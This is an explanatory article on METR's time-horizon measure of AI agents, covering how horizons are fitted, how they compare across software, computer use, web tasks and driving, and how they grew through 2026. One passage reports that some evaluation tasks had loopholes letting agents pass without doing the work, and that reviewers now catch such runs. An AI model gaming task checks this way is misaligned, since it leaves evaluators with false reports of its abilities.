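# How far AI agents' task horizons differ between software, computer use, the web and the physical world

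## Task horizons and the week-long limit

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking one action after another. An AI model, usually a large language model, chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. An agent repairing software, for example, will open files, change a line, run the tests and return to the files if the tests fail. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to do them. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take such a person two hours.

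METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Until then, researchers had mostly compared models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. The time a person needs for a task gives a common unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to put a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds on the same chart as a 2025 model with a horizon of 110 minutes. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months in between.

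The unit also allows comparison between kinds of work. Agents have far longer horizons in software and mathematics than in operating a desktop computer, completing tasks on websites, or controlling a vehicle or robot. Agents may be bad at seeing and handling anything that is not text. Or long projects may go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the domain, and the problems take longer to appear in software. The distinction matters most for week-long projects, meaning coherent pieces of work that take a skilled person about 40 working hours.

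### How METR measures a horizon

For the original study, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program could score. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, took people seconds. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run up to thirty times faster.

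METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they could. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean would. Researchers estimated the human time for tasks that had no usable timing. Next, METR ran each AI agent on the same tasks, typically six to eight times per task, and marked each run as a success or a failure.

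The last step is to fit a curve to the results. For each agent the curve gives the probability of success on a task as

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number x into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. The fitting procedure picks the values of h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how steeply performance falls on longer tasks. Each time t doubles, the odds of success shrink by a factor of e^β. A March 2026 note by METR uses natural logarithms for the same curve, so its slope is β divided by ln 2, and a β of 0.6 would appear there as about 0.87.

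Using the logarithm of human time makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from ten hours to twenty. This would be a poor choice if human time had little to do with how hard a task is for a machine, as with arithmetic, but on METR's tasks the two are fairly closely related. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation in models' average success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a later reanalysis of 228 tasks, also found human time a good guide to difficulty overall, though the relation is less regular between about two and thirty minutes.

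### One half and four fifths

A 50% success rate is statistically convenient because the data determine the curve most precisely there, but it is a low standard for anyone who wants the work done. METR therefore also reports the 80% horizon, which is how long a task takes a human at the point where the same curve crosses 80% success.

In the formula, σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, h, divided by 2 to the power of 1.39/β. With β = 0.6, the divisor is almost exactly 5. An agent that completes 40-hour projects half the time would then have an 80% horizon of about eight hours. To complete 40-hour projects 80% of the time, it would need a 50% horizon of about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

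| Human time of the task | Success with a 50% horizon of 40 hours | Success with a 50% horizon of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (one day) | 80% | 94% |
| 40 hours (one week) | 50% | 80% |
| 200 hours (five weeks) | 20% | 50% |

A β of 0.6 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. In that range, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 160 to 240 hours to complete week-long projects 80% of the time. For a 90% success rate, it would need a 50% horizon of about 500 hours at β = 0.6. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

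The slope is also the less reliable of the two fitted numbers. Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. METR's March note tested how much this matters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the data so that the model had passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. Removing a few failures on easy tasks thus shrank the gap between the two horizons from roughly tenfold to roughly fourfold. Fitting one common slope to all models predicted unseen tasks better than fitting a slope for each, which is some reason to trust a typical slope over that of any single model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) instead treats the decline in success on longer tasks as the result of a hazard rate, the chance of a fatal error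 in the next unit of a task given none so far.

### Three misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. But an agent that runs all night may be working on a task that a person would finish in a morning. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects when horizons will reach a 40-hour working week, also distinguishes task difficulty from running time.

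A series of short tasks does not count as one long task, so forty unrelated one-hour bug fixes are not a week-long project, even if they fill a week. Similarly, solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could each solve one without communicating. METR wants tasks that are hard to divide this way. Its typical example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers what has already failed.

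The third mistake is to assume that an agent has an even chance of completing every task at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is mostly an average of tasks the agent consistently completes and tasks it consistently fails. Running the agent again will often not help, because many of the failures are on tasks it cannot do.

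"Skilled" here means that METR's professionals knew their trade but not the particular project, much like a new employee or a freelance contractor. A one-week horizon is therefore a week of an outsider's work. To measure how much slower outsiders are, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. By that ratio, a project that takes a contractor 40 hours might take an experienced insider between about two hours and a working day.

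### Agents and what they work through

A language model by itself only turns input into output. The scaffold, the software around the model, makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop of observing and acting. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, carries out the action the model returns, and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out. Before each evaluation, METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and chooses one that suits the model. The resulting horizon therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold can lengthen it.

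How agents read and act on their work also differs by domain. In software, they mostly read and write text, such as files, commands and error messages. Nearly all of a language model's knowledge comes from text, and text is exact, in that a file name is either right or wrong. A web page has something similar behind the picture people see, a structured text called the DOM (document object model) that lists the page's headings, links, fields and buttons. An agent can read the DOM and select a button by its label.

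Many programs offer no such text, so the agent has to use the graphical interface, with its windows, buttons and pages, by mouse and keyboard. It has to interpret a screenshot and then find the exact place on the screen for the action it intends, a step researchers call grounding. Agents have become much better at this. OpenAI says *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, can fill in forms, update customer records and troubleshoot problems it sees on screen, and reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

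In vehicles and robots, the agent receives camera images and other sensor readings, and its outputs control motors that move a physical body. A desktop program will usually wait while the model computes its next step, but traffic keeps moving, and a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake.

An agent can often do the same task through more than one of these channels. It could change a customer's address with a database command, through the DOM of a web form, or by clicking and typing in a window. Deciding what the address should be is equally hard in each case, so differences in success probably come from the interface.

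### The state of the week-long limit

As of December 2026, nobody has shown an agent that completes open-ended week-long projects reliably and without supervision. Agents can now do some tasks of that length, which they could not do a year earlier. METR published its latest measurement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that measurement that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which people had clearly spent more than a week on.

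What remains of the limit depends on its qualifications, such as "reliably". If the working week in Faisal's report is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, a slope of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at about one day. At the reported pace, agents would close that fivefold gap in a little over eight months, though only on tasks like those in METR's suite.

Those tasks are mainly verifiable, meaning that a program can check their results quickly. Models have fallen short on open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work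 of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

People still often supervise agents on much shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, according to new OpenAI figures, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help.

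*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a harsher conclusion from OpenAI's data. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times their horizon for work inside OpenAI, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction and some of the researchers' requests may be impossible for anyone to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. But even if the 12-minute estimate were ten times too low, the horizon would be only two hours.

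None of this evidence comes from directly testing agents on many open-ended, week-long projects. In March 2026 METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. Part of the limit may therefore come from a lack of long enough tests.

Three problems might explain the rest. Agents may misread screens or surroundings and act in the wrong place often enough to spoil a long job. They may lose track of the task state, meaning the current facts, constraints and earlier decisions they need to finish. They may also depend on fast feedback, such as a test that fails within seconds, whereas the flaws in a badly chosen research question may not show for months. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle where clear feedback was missing. The last two problems would limit agents in every domain, even if perception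 and interface handling were perfect.

Finally, the measure may be inaccurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then actually be 17 or 92 hours.

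## Comparing horizons across nine benchmarks

METR's original time horizons came from software and research tasks, so they didn't show whether an agent that can handle an hour of programming can also handle an hour of other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), by Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa, one of the creators of the measure, was the first systematic attempt to find out. It converted published scores from nine existing benchmarks, ranging from mathematics contests to driving, into time horizons. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. That estimate is now well over a year old and rests on more assumptions than the original software horizons.

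### From a score to a horizon

METR's original method requires a result for every task, but public leaderboards usually give one overall percentage per benchmark. Kwa and Cheng therefore used two procedures, depending on how detailed the available results were.

Where they had results for each task, or at least separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, they used maximum likelihood to find the values of h and β in the logistic curve that made the observed scores most probable. They could estimate both values because scores at several task lengths show where success passes one half and how quickly it falls off.

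An overall score alone can't determine both h and β. In those cases Kwa and Cheng assumed a β of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's own suite, and searched for the h that reproduced the agent's score. For any candidate h, the curve gives a predicted success rate on each task, and the average of these rates is the predicted overall score. This prediction always rises with h, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

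Suppose, for example, that every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and that an agent completes 40% of them. Then

0.4 = σ(0.6(log₂ h − log₂ 2))

The natural logarithm of the odds of success, 0.4/0.6, is about −0.41. Dividing by the slope gives −0.68, so h is 0.68 doublings below two minutes, or 2 × 2^−0.68 ≈ 1.25 minutes. The answer changes little if the tasks vary somewhat in length. With equal numbers of one-minute and four-minute tasks, a 40% score gives a horizon of about 1.2 minutes.

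Multiple-choice tests needed an allowance for guessing. Someone who knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so METR raised the bottom of the curve to the chance score, c:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

On a four-option test, an agent would therefore score 62.5% on questions at its 50% horizon.

METR also accounted for human failures, because the time of a successful attempt understates the difficulty of a task that most people fail. Where it knew how often people failed, it used the total time that randomly chosen people would need if they tried the task one after another until one succeeded. If all attempts take equally long, that is the time of one attempt divided by the success rate. People completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, so METR raised all of OSWorld's human times by 38%. It didn't adjust the times in its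 own suite, where many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as not really trying.

Kwa and Cheng checked the overall-score procedure on METR's own suite, for which they already had proper horizons. The two sets of horizons differed by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. But the assumed slope of 0.6 was the average from that same suite, so the check could not show how well the procedure works on a benchmark with a different slope.

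### The gap in 2025

The table gives METR's results for the best models in the first half of 2025.

| Kind of work | Benchmark | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own suite | about 100 minutes | about 4 months since 2024 |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
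| Mathematics contests | MATH, Mock AIME | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a desktop | OSWorld | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to software |
| Completing tasks on websites | WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to software |
| Driving | Tesla FSD | derived from the distance between driver takeovers | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | no meaningful horizon | no meaningful trend |

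METR put the gap at 40 to 100 times in its summary, about 50 times in its discussion of the results, and about 100 times for OSWorld alone in its conclusion. The ratio also depends on which benchmark represents software, because horizons on the software and reasoning benchmarks span a factor of four. For example, a two-minute horizon is 25 times shorter than a 50-minute one and 100 times shorter than a 200-minute one.

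Anyone can roughly reproduce the middle figure. According to Epoch AI, people took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld's tasks, and the best system on the leaderboard in 2025 scored 42.5%. METR's correction for human failures raises the median to 155 seconds. If every task took that long, that score would mean a horizon of about 1.8 minutes, which is 55 times shorter than 100 minutes.

A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at one doubling every four months, so METR put computer use about two years behind the software and reasoning benchmarks. If both keep doubling at that pace, computer use will reach each horizon length about two years after software. METR thought that even domains with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. At the pace of Tesla's driving software, though, 5.6 doublings would take more than nine years.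 METR had little evidence about domains with short horizons beyond OSWorld and WebArena, so it could not say whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

Poor tools were one possible explanation for the gap. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined, often after the agent had planned the right steps. But METR doubted that this could explain the results on WebArena, where agents could read the DOM and still had similarly short horizons. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons as a measure, METR again put the gap at 40 to 100 times and named poor perception as one cause.

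Some of the difference may reflect how hard people had tried to get good results. METR gave models enough computing time on its own suite for their performance to level off, while many public leaderboard scores came from a mixture of scaffolds. A better scaffold on OSWorld would have narrowed the gap even with the same model.

### Where the human times came from

METR's suite included measured human times for about 146 of its 170 tasks. Many of the other benchmarks had none, and Kwa estimated some of the missing times from personal experience. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa assumed typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on practice for job interviews. Kwa based the times for MATH, a set of competition problems, on attempting 28 of them and solving 24 correctly.

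The AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which puts the last question at about 24 minutes. Kwa also assumed that a strong but not outstanding contestant has a 10% chance of solving it, so correcting for failures raises its time to about four hours. A horizon of over an hour on the AIME therefore doesn't mean that models solve problems that would take a contestant an hour. METR acknowledged that the horizons would be shorter if the times were based on the best contestants.

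The human completion times also reflect different levels of familiarity with the work. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. METR's own suite uses the times of newcomers, who are much slower. These two software benchmarks could therefore give very different horizons for the same ability. OSWorld uses the lengths of recorded demonstrations.

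Even METR's measured times are noisy. In March 2026 METR estimated that about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. This noise exaggerates the lengths of the longest tasks, because tasks that look extremely long are disproportionately those with overestimated times. METR's best guess was that removing the noise would shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

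Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but an error in the same direction across a whole benchmark does not. Such an error doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same number, but it can badly distort the ratio between two domains. For example, if software times were too long by the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's robustness check, and desktop times were too short by the same factor, a reported 100-fold gap would really be about 19-fold. With the errors reversed, it would be about 530-fold. Equal errors in the same direction would cancel. OSWorld's times came from a different source, so its error could be larger or smaller than 2.3, but only a very large error would remove the gap altogether.

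METR's uneven treatment of human failures probably made the gap look too small. It lengthened OSWorld's human times to account for failures but left its own suite unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises METR's software horizons by 28 to 47%. If the 2025 models' horizons rose by the same amount, a gap of 100 times would become roughly 130 to 150 times. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, though this hasn't been tested. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and since newer models' horizons depend more on them, the error could also distort the doubling time.

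### A slope borrowed from software

METR had no task-by-task results for OSWorld, so it estimated the benchmark's horizon by assuming that success falls with task length as it does in software. The effect of this assumption depends on the score. The table applies the same conversion to a benchmark of two-minute tasks, using the assumed slope, half that slope and twice that slope.

| Score on two-minute tasks | Horizon if β = 0.3 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
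|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 seconds | 24 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 40% | 47 seconds | 75 seconds | 95 seconds |
| 80% | 49 minutes | 10 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The slope makes little difference to the horizon when an agent scores near 50%. The best OSWorld agents in 2025 scored a little over 40%, so the assumed slope probably didn't distort their horizon much. It could distort estimates of growth more. An improvement from 20% to 40% triples the horizon at the assumed slope, but would increase it nearly tenfold at half that slope and less than double it at twice that slope. The borrowed slope therefore matters more to the finding that computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons than to the size of the gap between them.

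The problem gets worse as scores rise. A score of 80% could correspond to a horizon of under five minutes or of most of an hour, even though no task in this example is longer than two minutes. METR saw this effect on LiveCodeBench, where it could estimate the real slope and found it well above 0.6. Assuming a slope of 0.6 gave OpenAI's high-scoring o4-mini a much longer horizon than the detailed results supported. METR put task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena at the top of its list of future experiments.

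### When longer tasks are not harder

A horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for the agent, so METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models on it had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, the odds of failure rise by only 28% with each doubling of the time a human needs, compared with 82% at a slope of 0.6.

Video questions failed the test. METR used the length of the video as the time a person would need to answer, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the trend continued, its accuracy would drop below 50% only on videos longer than about 17 hours, but the benchmark has none longer than one hour. A person with a video player would also rarely watch the whole recording to answer one question.

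Irrelevant footage might have hidden the relationship, so METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in a second benchmark, CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, but the data were also consistent with no decline. METR suspected that a question about a long video involves no more steps than one about a short clip. A longer programming task usually has more steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result.

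SWE-Lancer is harder to explain because horizons work well on other software benchmarks. It consists of freelance programming jobs and the prices clients paid for them. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, but it had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. In January 2026 METR still did not know why. Price may be a poor proxy for time, or something about freelance jobs may make the larger ones no harder for models. If METR had chosen SWE-Lancer to represent software, it would have had no software horizon to compare with OSWorld's.

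The relationship can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, human time predicted which questions the older GPT-4 Turbo got wrong, but it hardly predicted the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most questions right. Its errors may come from faulty questions or from gaps in knowledge that have little to do with how long a question takes a human. METR left out individual results where the relationship was too weak.

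For ordinary office work, task length may only weakly affect AI success. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 41 language models to more than 6,000 kinds of mainly text-based work. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each response without edits. On average, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. That is about 0.08 per doubling, roughly a seventh of METR's usual slope and well below METR's minimum of 0.25.

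With a slope this low, the horizon is almost meaningless. If time is in minutes, which fits the reported success rates, the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted crosses 50% at about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, and 80% at under three seconds, which is too short for any useful job. A low slope also inflates the growth rate. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which Mertens and colleagues translate into a doubling of the horizon every 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.6, the same improvement would double the horizon about every year and a half, close to the pace METR found for driving.

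Workers reported the task durations themselves, and errors in those reports would make the curve flatter. But the errors could account for a sevenfold difference only if they were larger than the real differences in length between tasks. The survey also tested single written responses, so agents working over many steps might show a steeper decline. Its results are still a reason not to assume that a slope measured in one domain applies to another. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant decline with length in roughly half of the job families, such as management or legal work.

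### Equal ratios, unequal steps

Even if the human completion times were perfectly accurate and every slope were known, a tenfold gap between two domains could mean different things at different task lengths. The Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian examined this for METR's software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together, using the record of who answered each question correctly. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with time. They predicted results on groups of tasks that they had left out of the calculation, and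 their estimates did better than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures they tried.

Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

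In 2025, agents' horizons were roughly 2 minutes in computer use and roughly 100 minutes in software. That gap is 5.6 doublings, of which 3.9 fall in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If desktop tasks followed the same pattern, agents' ability on them would have been much closer to their ability in software than the fiftyfold ratio suggests, and a rapid rise from 2 minutes to 30 would be less impressive than it looks. But the flat stretch comes from METR's particular software tasks, and desktop tasks may have no flat stretch or have one at other lengths.

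Nobody knows how the curve continues beyond 30 hours, where the data end. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could become unusually flat or steep. So a fiftyfold gap between a desktop horizon of 50 minutes and a software horizon of about 40 hours might represent a much larger or smaller difference in ability than the fiftyfold gap of 2025.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare models by their ability scores from item-response theory instead of in minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's chart ranks models well even where its minutes are questionable. However, ability scores don't help much in comparing domains, because scores on software tasks and desktop tasks have no common unit. For robotics, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a measure other than human time may work better.

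### Since July 2025

METR does not appear to have repeated the nine-benchmark comparison. In September 2026 its main page on time horizons still referred readers to the 2025 results for other domains, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues concerns abilities relevant to AI research and development. The ratio of 40 to 100 therefore describes the models of early 2025. Applying it to a current software horizon would assume that horizons in both domains have grown at the same rate since then.

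Newer work has extended the method to more benchmarks, with similar reservations. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted horizons to a collection of mathematical programming problems. Under two different assumptions about how success declines as problems take humans longer, the model rankings matched closely and the horizons were of the same order of magnitude. The paper still treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of human times and the type of task.

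*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human times for benchmarks that have none. It estimates how hard tasks are for AI models and uses METR's tasks to learn how that difficulty relates to human time. This could save much expensive timing in software and related work. It would be unsuitable for measuring the gap between software and computer use, because it assumes that tasks equally hard for models take people equally long. If models found a two-minute desktop task as hard as a two-hour programming task, the method would estimate that the desktop task takes people two hours, and the gap would disappear.

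## Software, machine-learning research and mathematics

Agents' measured horizons are longest in software, and they have grown more than twentyfold since METR compared the nine benchmarks. The horizon rose from 100 minutes in early 2025 to about 12 hours by February 2026, and METR's November update reportedly puts the newest models at about a working week. The evidence has weakened as the horizons have grown. METR timed people on most of its short tasks, but it relies mainly on estimates for tasks that take a day or longer, and the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks.

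### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

In early 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. Programs and human reviewers still search the agents' runs for such passes, and METR corrects the scores of the runs they catch.

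The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the 14.

The additional tasks reduced the statistical uncertainty. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of horizons consistent with the data) fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. When ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, such intervals widened by only 14%, not counting any systematic error.

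Changing the task suite also changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the different tasks and to chance. Because older models' horizons tended to fall and newer models' to rise, and the set of models also changed slightly, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

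METR combines software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks into one horizon per model, and its main page gives no separate figure for cybersecurity. An agent with a 12-hour horizon overall could have a much longer or shorter one in cybersecurity. The human times are also not quite comparable between fields, because the people METR timed on software tasks had more experience than those it timed on machine learning and cybersecurity. If less experienced people work more slowly, an equally able agent would have a longer horizon in those two fields than in software engineering.

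### From minutes to sixteen hours

The table shows how far successive models were from a 40-hour week on this suite. The first four rows are METR's figures from early 2026, which may differ from its current figures because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted in January how long horizons would be by the end of the year.

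| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 0.15% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 30% |

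The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than one working day to more than a week and a half. It is wide because estimating where an agent's success rate drops below one half requires failures as well as successes, and Opus 4.6 left few tasks unsolved. It solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours at least once. Cotra therefore doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

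Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the same 19 tasks at least once, but only four consistently. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour, or about 3% of a working week.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Sixteen hours is two fifths of a working week, so the suite could no longer show whether a model had reached a full week. METR had not published horizons for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

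### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new suite of longer tasks, Time Horizon 2. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal says that most of the times given for humans to complete the new suite's tasks are estimates.

Timing people on such tasks is expensive because one attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a week, and a reliable average requires several attempts, some of which will fail. Estimates cost much less, but METR found that its researchers' estimates could be off by a factor of four. At that error, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. If estimators share a tendency to overestimate long tasks, the horizons will be too long.

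Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. If this is a 50% horizon, these models have just reached 40 hours, and their 80% horizon would be about eight hours at the usual slope. It would be only four hours if the gap between the two horizons were tenfold, as METR initially measured for Opus 4.6.

An indirect estimate gives a similar result. Naam discusses a method that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. For OpenAI's models, it gives an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours, 33 times the roughly 16 minutes that Naam derives from the company's internal work. However, the same method produced the 26.7 hours that Naam cites for the leading models in September, which at the usual slope would mean a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours. Any error in METR's human times also affects both results. These 80%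 horizons range from 4 to 26.7 hours, all less than a full working week.

### When horizons reached 40 hours

Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Combining that suite with older results gives 196 days since 2019. Faisal's figure is shorter than METR's estimate for the period since 2023 but longer than its estimate for the period since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show that growth sped up during 2026.

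*The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 paper on whether companies will build software instead of buying it, extrapolates from a doubling time of 129 days. At that rate, the 50% horizon should reach 40 hours around December 2026. This is consistent with Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in late November 2025, since growing from 5.3 to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or about 375 days.

The date is only approximate. The same calculation gives early July 2026 if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the top of its confidence interval, and the end of March 2027 if it was at the bottom. With the central estimate, a doubling time of 89 days gives August 2026, and 196 days gives June 2027. If the doubling time stayed at 129 days and the 50% horizon stayed five times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would reach 40 hours about ten months after the 50% horizon did, or around October 2027.

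The reported result of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is slightly ahead of the trend from Opus 4.5, which predicts a little over 25 hours for the month of GPT-6 Astra's release. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the result gives little reason to think that progress departed from the earlier trend.

Experts' forecasts changed quickly over the same period. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. The reported horizon of a working week is at the upper end of the January forecast and well below the March one.

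### Projects longer than a week

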